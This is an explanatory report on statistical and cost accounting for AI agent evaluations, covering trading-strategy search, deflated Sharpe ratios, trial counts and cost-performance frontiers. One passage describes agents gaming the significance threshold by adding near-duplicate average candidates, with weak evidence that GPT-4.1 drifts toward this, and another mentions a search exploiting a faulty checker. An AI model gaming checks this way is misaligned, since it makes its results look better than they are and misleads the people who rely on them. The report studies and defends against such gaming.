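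The threshold for this search was 1.21. If the returns are close to normal, the calculation in annual terms is (1.69 − 1.21) × √5 = 1.07, and Φ(1.07) is 0.86, the value that Gençay reports. The strategy failed because it needed a ratio of about 1.95 to pass. If it had been the only strategy tested, the threshold would have been zero and the value above 0.999, making the same backtest strong evidence.

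On data from 2022–2025, which the agent never saw, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18. It returned 4.7% over the four years, while holding the stocks returned 40.8%.

The probability of backtest overfitting is a different check on the same search. To calculate it, Gençay divided the 2017–2021 data into 16 blocks and used all 12,870 ways of choosing eight of them. For each choice, the method finds the strategy that did best on the chosen eight blocks and its rank on the other eight. The probability of overfitting is the share of choices for which that rank is no better than the median.

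For the 102 trials, this probability was 0.01. Most of the candidates lost money, so the winner could easily keep its rank without making much. A low value therefore means that the winner is reliably better than the other candidates, which may all be bad. In a search over 39 exchange-traded funds, the probability was 0.80, and the agent's best Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 to −0.23 in held-out years.

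The two checks also require different records. Calculating the Deflated Sharpe Ratio requires the trial count, the spread of the scores and some statistics of the winner's returns. Estimating the probability of overfitting requires the full return series of every candidate, including the failures, so the harness has to save these series during the search.

### Counting trials that resemble one another

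K(N) assumes independent trials, but agents often revise earlier candidates, so many of their strategies trade alike. Ten identical strategies amount to only one trial. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) simulates 500 strategies that have no edge. The largest absolute score averaged 3.26 standard deviations when the strategies were independent, but only 0.77 when they were perfectly correlated, which is about what a single strategy would produce.

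Researchers estimate the effective number of trials in several ways. The Kish formula uses the average correlation ρ between the strategies' returns:

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With an average correlation of 0.05, 100 trials count as about 17 independent ones. Other methods estimate the number of independent patterns in the returns from the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix, or group strategies that behave alike and count the groups. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reduces 2,304 trials to nine groups. Even with nine, the strategy's monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09 was below the threshold of 0.11, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.40. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) compares the strategies' parameter settings instead of their returns. This method could count two settings as different when they lead to nearly the same trades.

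Whether a strategy passes can depend on how independent trials are counted. In the follow-up experiments, Gençay found that about 100 trials amounted to 10 to 32 independent ones by the Kish formula and 6 to 8 by an eigenvalue method. Using an effective number would have lowered the thresholds by 0.19 to 0.36. If the same reduction applied to the earlier search, whose threshold was 1.21, the contrarian strategy's deflated value would be between 0.93 and 0.97, so it could pass or fail. The poor held-out result supports the stricter count, but a single case can't settle which method is right.

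An agent that knows the threshold can also lower it by adding candidates with average scores. Each one increases the trial count, which raises K, but also narrows the spread of the scores. In a ledger of 100 trials, one such candidate raises K by about 0.1% and lowers the standard deviation by about 0.5%, so the threshold falls. Adding 30 exactly average candidates to a ledger of 30 would lower the threshold by about a fifth.

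Gençay tested this by inserting 30 near-average duplicates into 12 recorded searches, and the threshold fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for the spread reduced the fall to 0.05, and never letting the threshold go down prevented it. There is slight evidence that a model may drift toward this behavior. When GPT-4.1 was shown a threshold that could fall, 69% of its candidates were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it wasn't shown the threshold. With three searches in each condition, that difference could easily be chance.

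For the same reason, Gençay uses the full trial count while a search is running and calculates the effective number only afterwards. A report can give both counts so readers can see how much the verdict depends on the correction.

### What a trial count can't correct

Deflation assumes that every backtest uses only information available at the time. Gençay planted a strategy that violated this assumption by trading on the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7, its deflated value was 1.00, and it also passed the test for overfitting. Testing it on the held-out years didn't reveal the problem either, because it used the next day's return there too, and its Sharpe ratio rose to 51.5. The remedy was to build the agent's tools so that the agent couldn't select any feature containing future data.

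A language model can bring future data into a backtest less visibly, because its training text may describe the test period. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers, most of them about trading with language models. In 51 of them, the test period was not known to fall after the model's training cutoff, and 50 of those 51 papers had no control for what the model might have memorized.

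Hiding company names is weak protection against a model's memory of those companies. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, removed names, dates and price moves from news stories and asked commercial models to pick the right company from four in the same sector. The models were right in 62 to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. A strategy that benefits from such memory may look excellent regardless of how many trials were run.

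### Too few years to recognize a good strategy

The main objection to deflation is that it rejects most good strategies along with the bad ones. In the search with 102 trials, a strategy needed a Sharpe ratio of about 1.95 to pass. A strategy with a true ratio of 1, which would be very good, would reach 1.95 in a five-year backtest only about 2% of the time, and one with a true ratio of 1.5 only about 16% of the time.

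A held-out test avoids the penalty for the number of trials, but it still has too little data. The usual test statistic is the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, and a result is significant if this is at least about 2. Gençay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years to reach 2. That is the average outcome, so the strategy has only an even chance of passing after eleven years. It would need about 22 years to have an 80% chance.

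In one of Gençay's own comparisons, a strategy of following recent trends, which has a long record in published research, returned 55% over nine held-out years. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.49 and its test statistic about 1.5, so it didn't pass. In another test, the agent repeated a smaller search five times. All five winners made money in the held-out years, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but none passed deflation. These profits are weak evidence of missed opportunities, since holding the stocks had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over the same years.

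The follow-up experiments don't establish how large the problem is. Gençay ran 37 searches in which a candidate had to beat the rising threshold, and 36 of them accepted no strategy. All 16 searches without a threshold reported one. No strategy from either group did well enough on held-out data to rule out a true ratio of zero, but the intervals typically extended about 0.9 in each direction, so they could rule out only very large edges. Gençay also didn't plant a strategy with a known, real edge, so the experiments don't measure how many good strategies the threshold would reject.

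A failed test therefore means the evidence is too weak, and the strategy may still be good. More data or trading many unrelated assets would help. The easiest remedy is to test fewer ideas, because the result of testing a single hypothesis written down in advance needs almost no discount.

### Seeds are not candidates

Many reported trial counts are only counts of repeated runs. Of the 75 papers in Zhang's audit that tested a trading method, 23 reported a number of trials. In 13 of them, the number was how many times a single configuration was run with different random seeds, usually three to five. The other 10 reported how many candidates or configurations were searched. Seven more papers reported a result adjusted for the size of the search, so 17 of the 75 (23%) disclosed their search or corrected for it.

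Even this was more than Zhang had predicted before the audit, which was that fewer than 10% would do so. The papers came from one curated collection, so the share may differ elsewhere. Language models coded the papers, and a second coder agreed about trial counts in 89% of the 18 papers it checked.

Repeating a configuration shows how much its results vary from run to run, but not how many other configurations the researchers tried and dropped. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations. Running each one five times makes 60 runs. A researcher who picks the configuration with the best average chooses among 12 options, while one who picks the best single run chooses among 60.

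The difference in luck is larger than you would expect from these numbers. Suppose all 12 configurations are equally good and single runs vary with standard deviation σ. The best of 60 runs will be about 2.35σ above the true value on average. An average of five runs varies by only σ/√5, so the best of 12 averages will be about 1.66σ/√5, or 0.74σ, above it. Neither choice averages out luck in the market, because all 60 runs use the same market history.

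One of the 18 studies that Xu, Wang and colleagues reviewed tested a trading agent called FinMem. The researchers ran five repetitions and a significance test, but they had chosen the agent's risk setting by seeing which one earned most during the test period. The repetitions don't correct for that choice. None of the 18 studies adjusted its results for the number of configurations tried.

### Limits on the search

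A benchmark can also keep the discount small by limiting the number of trials. In Quant-Arena, a model writes strategies for picking Chinese stocks and sees summary results for 2022 and 2023. It can score up to five candidates and then submits one, which the platform runs once on sealed data from 2024. Even with only five trials, a strategy can score well by luck, because two years is a short period. The best of five strategies with no edge would have an expected Sharpe ratio of 0.84.

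Qian and colleagues also ran each of the nine models without feedback, so each run produced and submitted only one draft. At each model's best settings, scores fell from the research period to the sealed year by 12.4 points out of 100 with feedback and by 7.7 without. Choosing among candidates within a run can't explain the 7.7-point drop, since there was only one candidate. That drop may reflect a harder year or the different formula for the sealed score. The additional 4.7-point drop with feedback suggests that some of what the models learned from it applied only to 2022 and 2023.

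Feedback still helped, raising the sealed score by 5.7 points on average. The discount for the best of five would probably be too large here, because only three of the nine runs submitted the candidate that did best in the research period.

The cap also applies to each run separately. Qian and colleagues tried 38 combinations of model and reasoning effort, each with and without feedback, giving 76 results for the same sealed year. Only GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, in one run, beat the market, returning 18.4% compared with 17.1%. Someone who picks that result out of 76 should discount it, even though its run scored at most five candidates.

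The leaderboard also includes Kepler-1, a strategy that nearly doubled its money in 2024 and comes from the company that runs the benchmark. The paper gives no trial count for it, so a reader can't tell how much to discount that result.

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a more elaborate system for limiting trials. The model proposes a trading rule in a fixed format, and ordinary code decides whether to test it. Invalid proposals are recorded but don't count as trials. The code rejects duplicates and near-duplicates before testing them, so a budget of 50 trials covers 50 distinct ideas. At most three rules go on to validation on a second period, where they share the 5% error rate. A third period can be used only once. The system records the access before reading the data, so a run that crashes still uses up the attempt.

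One rule sold options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, on Mondays and Tuesdays.

| | First period | Validation | One-use test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |

The rule passed every requirement in the first two periods, but Zhang rejected it after the third. The validation ratio is weaker evidence than it appears, because it covers only 43 trades in six months. The rule also came from the model's thirteenth run, so counting only that run's trials would leave out the twelve earlier runs, any of which could have produced the rule that went forward.

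### What to report

A search needs several counts, because each can change while the others stay the same.

| Count | What to include |
|---|---|
| Candidates proposed | Everything the model put forward, including duplicates |
| Candidates valid | Those the harness could run |
| Candidates scored | Those with a score that could influence the choice, which is the trial count |
| Candidates submitted | Those sent for final judgment |
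| Backtests per candidate | The periods, cost assumptions and parameter settings tried for each |
| Looks at the held-out test | Every time a person or an agent saw a held-out score |
| Seeds | Repeated runs of one configuration, and whether the result is their average or their best |
| Processor cost | Machine time for the backtests, separate from model calls |

The number of proposals can be a poor guide to the number of trials. In Gençay's main experiments, 99 of GPT-4.1's 100 proposals were valid, as were 80 of Claude Sonnet 5's. With an older harness that didn't check proposals as the model wrote them, all 60 proposals were invalid, so the search used tokens without running any trials.

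A single proposal can also lead to many trials. When Gençay took one proposal and refined its settings over a grid, the ledger grew to 21 entries. If an agent's own script tries 20 settings and returns the best, the report should count 20 trials, even if the harness received only one program. Some extra backtests make a lucky success less likely. Zhang's loop, for example, requires each rule to pass at both normal and higher trading costs. The report should state whether a candidate had to pass every backtest or only its best one.

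If researchers look at a held-out test only once, the number of trials in their search doesn't bias the held-out score. Repeated looks make the test part of the search. So does running 20 searches, each with one look, and publishing the one that passes, because about one in 20 will pass a 5% test by chance. Dehkordi and colleagues kept separate records of variants tried, money spent on models and every access to the test data. The Virtual Cell campaign kept separate totals for local experiments and official evaluations.

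Processor cost belongs with spending, but it needs its own line because a token count leaves it out.

When nobody recorded the full search, *QuantCortex* (2026) reports the ordinary performance figures, says they apply only to the strategies in the study, and does not calculate a Deflated Sharpe Ratio. A reader can also work out how many trials there could have been for a result to still pass. A Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over five years is 3.78 standard deviations above zero. It must exceed the threshold by 1.64 to pass, so the threshold can be at most 2.14, which corresponds to about 35 independent trials if the scores vary only as much as chance would make them. If the researchers probably tried hundreds of independent strategies, the result fails whatever the exact number was.

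### Outside finance

The Sharpe ratio is specific to investment returns, but the same discount applies to any noisy score. Suppose an agent like Karpathy's makes 100 changes to a training program, and retraining the same program with different seeds produces scores with a standard deviation of 0.002. If none of the changes has an effect, the best will appear to improve the score by about 2.53 × 0.002, or 0.005, so a reported gain of 0.004 would be no evidence of progress.

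Unlike finance researchers, who can't rerun the stock market from 2017 to 2021, machine learning researchers can create new data. Retraining the winning program with ten fresh seeds gives an estimate that the earlier selection hasn't biased, and with five-minute experiments it takes less than an hour of training. Low statistical power is therefore a much weaker objection when new experiments are quick to run.

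For an agent that writes code, Gençay suggests a final test on hidden cases, read alongside the number of programs the agent scored on the visible ones. For an agent that tests scientific hypotheses, he suggests controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false. The standard procedure sorts the p-values of all *m* hypotheses from smallest to largest and finds the largest *i* for which

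pᵢ ≤ 0.05 · i/m

It then accepts the *i* hypotheses with the smallest p-values. Suppose an agent tests 100 hypotheses. The four smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0008, 0.0014 and 0.004, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first four are 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0015 and 0.002, so the procedure accepts the first three. A reader who saw only the fourth result would probably have found its p-value of 0.004 convincing.

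In the formula, *m* must include every hypothesis the agent tested, not just the ones it wrote up. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent or related only in certain ways, which may not hold when an agent chooses each hypothesis after seeing earlier results on the same data. Gençay hasn't tried these replacements outside finance.

A score needs to be adjusted for luck only when it is used to estimate something else, such as future returns or performance on hidden cases. No adjustment is needed when a program packs circles into a square and a checker confirms that none overlap, because the packing is equally good whether the search tried ten programs or a million. The trial count is still worth reporting for such tasks, because a larger search has more chances to find a fault in the checker, as AdaEvolve did with the transaction scheduler.

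## Putting the counts together in one comparison

After recording what each agent used, researchers have to choose how to compare the agents, and their choice can change which one ranks first. They can give every agent the same budget and compare scores, set a target score and compare the resources each agent needs to reach it, or compare each agent's full curve of score against resource use.

### A budget, a target or a whole curve

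Comparisons usually fix the budget for one resource, as when Zou and colleagues gave every agent 100 steps per task, but the other resources can still vary. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), language models competed at writing game-playing programs under the same limits on trial matches. GPT-6 Sol used 260 million tokens and won four gold medals, while Qwen 3.8 used 1,454 million and won three. Readers can see this difference in token use because the paper reports it for each run, along with the match limits.

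A fixed target suits someone who needs a result of a certain quality and wants it as cheaply as possible. The difficulty is that some runs never reach the target, and averaging only the successful ones makes an unreliable agent look cheap. Suppose a run succeeds with probability *q*, and successful and failed runs use *s* and *f* tokens on average. There are (1 − q)/q failures on average before the first success, so reaching the target takes

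s + f(1 − q)/q

tokens on average. If successful runs use 0.6 million tokens, failed runs use 1 million and 40% of runs succeed, the answer is 0.6 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.1 million, not 0.6 million. Researchers should also choose the target before seeing the results, since they could otherwise pick one that only their own agent happened to reach.

A curve of scores across budgets shows where the ranking changes, which a test at a single budget cannot. Tran and Kiela compared a single instance of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a team of instances working in sequence, on a question set called FRAMES. With a requested budget of 100 reasoning tokens, the team answered 46.2% of the questions correctly and the single instance 33.3%. With 1,000, the single instance was ahead, 55.1% to 50.7%. The team's lead at the smaller budget may be partly due to extra output, since it wrote almost four times as many visible words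 as the single instance.

### The cost-performance frontier

When agents differ in both cost and score, researchers often plot score against cost. An agent is on the cost-performance frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, if no other agent does at least as well on both and better on one. A buyer can ignore the agents off the frontier and choose among the rest according to budget.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) made an early and influential case for reporting agents this way. It compared three published coding agents with much simpler methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that come with example tests. One simple method called the model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, and stopped once a program passed the example tests. None of the published agents was significantly more accurate than this method, but two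 cost over 50% more and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times more.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that researchers must control for cost even if they don't care about saving money, because retrying alone raises accuracy and can be mistaken for a better design. They allowed that elaborate designs might help on problems harder than HumanEval's. In another experiment, they spent more at the start to find shorter prompts that kept the same accuracy. The total cost fell below that of the standard prompts after 1,350 tasks, a break-even point like the one for inherited state.

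*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026), a student workshop paper from the computational linguistics conference ACL, tested which ways of using extra tokens are worthwhile. The starting point is ReAct, a simple loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Revision adds one call that checks the finished attempt and may correct the answer. Voting makes three attempts and takes the most common answer, and synthesis has the model combine three attempts into one answer. Reflexion makes up to seven attempts, with a critique after each failure.

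All five used Gemini 2.5 Flash. HotPotQA and FEVER require looking up facts in Wikipedia, while GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per problem over three repetitions.

| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.3%, 9,162 | 62.2%, 3,508 | 75.7%, 3,720 |
| Revision | 39.2%, 12,399 | 63.7%, 5,996 | 85.9%, 4,752 |
| Voting | 44.4%, 27,846 | 63.3%, 10,752 | 79.2%, 11,434 |
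| Synthesis | 42.8%, 35,398 | 66.7%, 15,037 | 87.7%, 13,945 |
| Reflexion | 46.0%, 46,567 | 78.4%, 18,715 | 84.7%, 5,676 |

On GSM8K, the frontier consists of ReAct, revision and synthesis. Voting and Reflexion are not on it because revision is more accurate and uses fewer resources than either. On FEVER, only voting is not on the frontier.

Synthesis is on the FEVER frontier, but a mixture of two other methods would do better. Sending a random 76% of the problems to Reflexion and the rest to ReAct would use as many tokens on average as synthesis (15,037) and get about 74.5% right instead of 66.7%. Kapoor and colleagues therefore draw the frontier as a convex hull, which excludes any agent that such a mixture would beat.

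An agent on the frontier can still use many extra tokens for a small gain in accuracy. Going from revision to synthesis on GSM8K adds 1.8 points of accuracy for 9,193 more tokens per problem, or about 510,000 tokens for each additional correct answer. Simhadri also reports total tokens divided by correct answers, which is only 15,909 for synthesis because most of those answers were to problems that methods using fewer tokens also solve.

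Reflexion's results depend on access to the correct answers, which neither axis measures. Simhadri's version compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. A user who doesn't know the answers can't do this, so Reflexion would cost more and probably score lower in practice, as Simhadri points out. A plot with a single cost axis can also hide human help, inherited state and the number of candidates.

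### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times at a total cost of about $40,000. They covered nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, and their software recorded the tokens and cost of every run.

Each frontier was drawn twice, once in dollars and once in tokens. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, ran on eight benchmarks and was on the dollar frontier for one and the token frontier for three. Prices change quickly enough for the choice of unit to matter. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, had fallen by 80% since its release.

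The best-known finding is that raising reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model reasons, gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. For Anthropic's models, high effort meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens. The paper's abstract describes the finding as effort reducing accuracy in most runs, which is too strong because the 21 include ties. A fair coin would also give at least 21 heads in 36 tosses about a fifth of the time. The result is good evidence that more effort doesn't reliably help, but not that it usually hurts.

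A newer model's score can depend heavily on its effort setting. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tested 23 agents on designing software specifications. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.447 at its maximum effort setting and 0.274 at its high setting. The high setting cost $0.47 per task, about a tenth as much as the maximum. More effort did not improve every model in the study.

Kapoor and colleagues also report that the choice of harness can change costs drastically. In their example, one agent cost $171 to run on a web-browsing benchmark and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two points. But the cheaper agent ran on GPT-5 and the other on Claude Sonnet 4, so the example doesn't separate the harness's effect on cost from the model's.

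A later result on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, is clearer. The best agent with the original harness scored 51.1% and cost $412. According to Princeton University's *HAL* website, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% for $87 in Claude Code, far better than it did in the original harness, and its score rose to 95.5% after people corrected grading errors. The university then declared the benchmark solved. It has since paused adding new models to the leaderboard, so its frontiers describe an older generation of agents.

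### AstaBench and access to tools

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 agents on more than 2,400 scientific research problems. It calculates all costs from one saved list of model prices and recalculates them whenever the list is updated, so a price cut doesn't favor agents tested later. The calculation includes discounts for cached input but not for slower or batched service.

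Access to information could also decide the ranking, because an agent with a better search engine for papers may win without reasoning any better. Bragg and colleagues provide standard tools, including a search engine limited to papers published before a set date. The leaderboard labels show whether each agent uses these tools, its own interface to the same material, or entirely custom tools. They also show how much of the agent's code and model is public.

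The table compares Asta v0, a specialized agent with custom tools, with ReAct running GPT-5 and the standard tools. Each entry gives the score and the cost per problem.

| Category | Asta v0 | ReAct with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | 62.2%, $0.58 | 54.6%, $0.30 |
| Code | 47.6%, $0.19 | 55.0%, $0.35 |
| Data analysis | 33.2%, $0.25 | 30.5%, $0.09 |
| End-to-end discovery | 68.8%, $12.57 | 36.1%, $0.49 |
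| Average | 53.0%, $3.40 | 44.0%, $0.31 |

On average, Asta v0 scored 9 points higher than ReAct at 11 times the cost, but end-to-end discovery accounts for about 8 of those points and nearly all the extra cost. A laboratory that only wants help with code would get better results from ReAct. The averages also exclude the engineering effort behind Asta v0, which Bragg and colleagues describe as significantly higher but don't quantify.

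That work may already have lost much of its value. The *AstaBench update* (2026) from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which runs the benchmark, reports a score of 55.3% for ReAct with Claude Opus 4.6. Based on its figures, the cost is about $2.20 per problem. If Asta v0 still costs $3.40, a general agent with a newer model now beats it on both cost and score. However, a Claude model grades the end-to-end category.

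Changes to a benchmark can alter costs too. An update to Ai2's *AstaBench* (2025) reports that two paper-search tasks each roughly doubled in cost when Ai2 revised their instructions. Reports should therefore give the benchmark's version with each cost figure.

### An invented comparison in full

The next example is invented. Agents A and B each run once on the same task, for 50 iterations.

| Count (invented figures) | Agent A | Agent B |
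|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 50 | 50 |
| Tokens used in the run | 2 million | 0.75 million |
| Clock time | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| Human help | none | 45 minutes |
| Inherited state | none | a library |
| Tokens used to make the library | none | 6 million |
| Candidates scored | 50 | 400 |
| Best score | 0.60 | 0.64 |

B did better than A at equal iterations, but it scored eight candidates per iteration to A's one. B also did better with fewer tokens, which is useful to someone who already has the library and can provide the help. Someone who had to build the library for this one task would need 6.75 million tokens for B, more than three times as many as for A.

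B finished in half the time, but perhaps only because it had more machines. If each candidate takes three minutes on one GPU, A used 2.5 GPU hours and B used 20. B would have needed about seven GPUs to finish in three hours.

For a total in dollars, assume $4 per 600,000 tokens, $2 per GPU hour and $100 per hour of human help.

| Cost (invented figures) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the run | $13 | $5 |
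| GPU time | $5 | $40 |
| Human help | none | $75 |
| Total for the run | $18 | $120 |
| Library | none | $40 |
| Total with the library | $18 | $160 |

On a plot of tokens against score, A drops off the frontier because B uses fewer tokens and scores higher. On a plot of the run's total cost against score, both are on the frontier, because B scores higher but costs over six times as much. Even if GPU time were free, five minutes of human help would cancel B's saving on tokens.

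The trial counts affect how much of B's 0.04 lead could be due to luck. If all candidates were equally good and their scores had independent random errors with standard deviation σ, the best of 400 would score about 0.71σ higher on average than the best of 50. That difference would be 0.014, about a third of B's lead, if σ were 0.02, and would equal the whole lead if σ were about 0.056.

None of these figures shows that B has the better search method, because B also had a library, help and more candidates. The next table lists comparisons that would distinguish between these explanations.

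| Question | What to compare | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Is B's lead partly luck in choosing the best candidate? | Both winners on a held-out test | Two tests |
| Was A already behind at B's token total? | A's best score at 0.75 million tokens | A's log |
| Did B need 400 candidates? | B's best score after its first 50 | B's log |
| Which search method is better? | Both agents with 2 million tokens, no library and no help | New runs of B, repeats of A |
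| How much did the help add? | B with the library, with and without help | New runs of B |
| Which is better for a single new task? | A with 6.75 million tokens, B with its library but no help | New runs of both |

If B still leads without the library and the help, its search method is better for that budget. If A leads without them and B leads only with its library, B's lead comes from the library. A buyer who will always have the library and a person on hand doesn't need either of these tests and needs only repeats of the original comparison and the held-out scores.

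### How many repeats are enough

One run per agent isn't enough to tell whether a difference of 0.04 is real. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero didn't remove the variation.

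If scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, detecting a true difference δ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7(σ/δ)²

runs of each agent. With σ = 1.5 points, which is typical of Bjarnason and colleagues' results, this gives 9 runs for a difference of 2 points and 36 for a difference of 1 point. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the same two numbers from their power analysis.

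Research agents are often tested on only a few tasks, so their average scores can vary much more from run to run. On one expense-report task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. For the invented agents, a standard deviation of 0.03 would require nine runs each, or 24.75 million tokens in total, not counting the library. If B received its human help in every run, its nine runs would also take almost seven hours of a person's time.

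This noise also affects frontiers. In Simhadri's HotPotQA results, voting beat synthesis by 1.6 points, but each method's accuracy varied by about 4 points between repetitions, so synthesis could easily be the better method. When a plot has dozens of agents with one run each, some will be on the frontier by luck, for the same reason that the best of many candidates looks better than it is.

### What existing logs can answer

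Researchers can often reduce the number of new runs a comparison needs by reusing logs from earlier ones. Oved and colleagues recounted 600 runs in tokens without repeating any searches. Similar logs can also be used to calculate the result at a smaller budget, the number of candidates, the share of failed calls and the cost at new prices.

Checking for exploits required rerunning some of the programs. The researchers reran only those that would have become the new best, which took about six reruns per search instead of two hundred. They wouldn't have needed any reruns if the scorer had also saved the share of the task each program completed.

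Logs can't show what an agent would have done without its library, with a larger budget or under a different time limit. They also can't replace repeated runs, since one log records only one outcome. Some records are also missing or misleading. Simhadri left out running time and tool calls because the logs didn't record them consistently. HAL's times come from hundreds of machines working at once, and waiting for the model provider can add delays that an ordinary user wouldn't see.

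A missing entry should be marked "not recorded", because readers will take a blank or a zero to mean that the agent used nothing. Sometimes a range is enough to rank the agents by cost. If nobody had recorded how long people helped B, its run would still have cost at least $45 in tokens and GPU time, more than A's $18. If the GPU time were also missing, the order would be unclear. The AstaBench leaderboard similarly accepts agents that lack logs or costs but warns that their results may not be comparable.

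### Expense and trade secrets

Keeping a full record of resources is cheap, because providers already report the tokens in each call and a harness can save them automatically. But full accounting also calls for repeated runs, which are expensive, and one objection is that few laboratories can afford them. Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment used 25.58 billion tokens, and even HAL skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on one benchmark because the run would have cost about $20,000. Oved and colleagues say the expense of full runs limited how many tasks and methods they could study.

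A laboratory with little money can still publish all its counts from a single run and make a weaker claim. It can also reserve repeat runs for the comparisons that matter most. Detecting a 20-point difference takes few repeats, and paying for 36 runs to detect a 1-point difference is wasteful if that difference wouldn't change anyone's choice.

Companies may also object that the counts reveal trade secrets. Totals reveal much less than logs do, since a reader can't reconstruct a prompt or a search method from the number of tokens, hours and candidates. But tokens per task would help a competitor estimate profit margins, and the cost of making a library would show how much the company invests in research. A company could publish ranges for these figures or let an outside evaluator verify the exact ones.

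Some companies will not publish any resource counts. AstaBench lists scores but no costs for some commercial agents, including SciSpace Deep Review. A buyer can still find out what such an agent costs to use by running it and reading the bill. But outsiders can't find out what it cost to make or how many versions the company tried, so its score can support a claim about the product but not that the company's research method is efficient.
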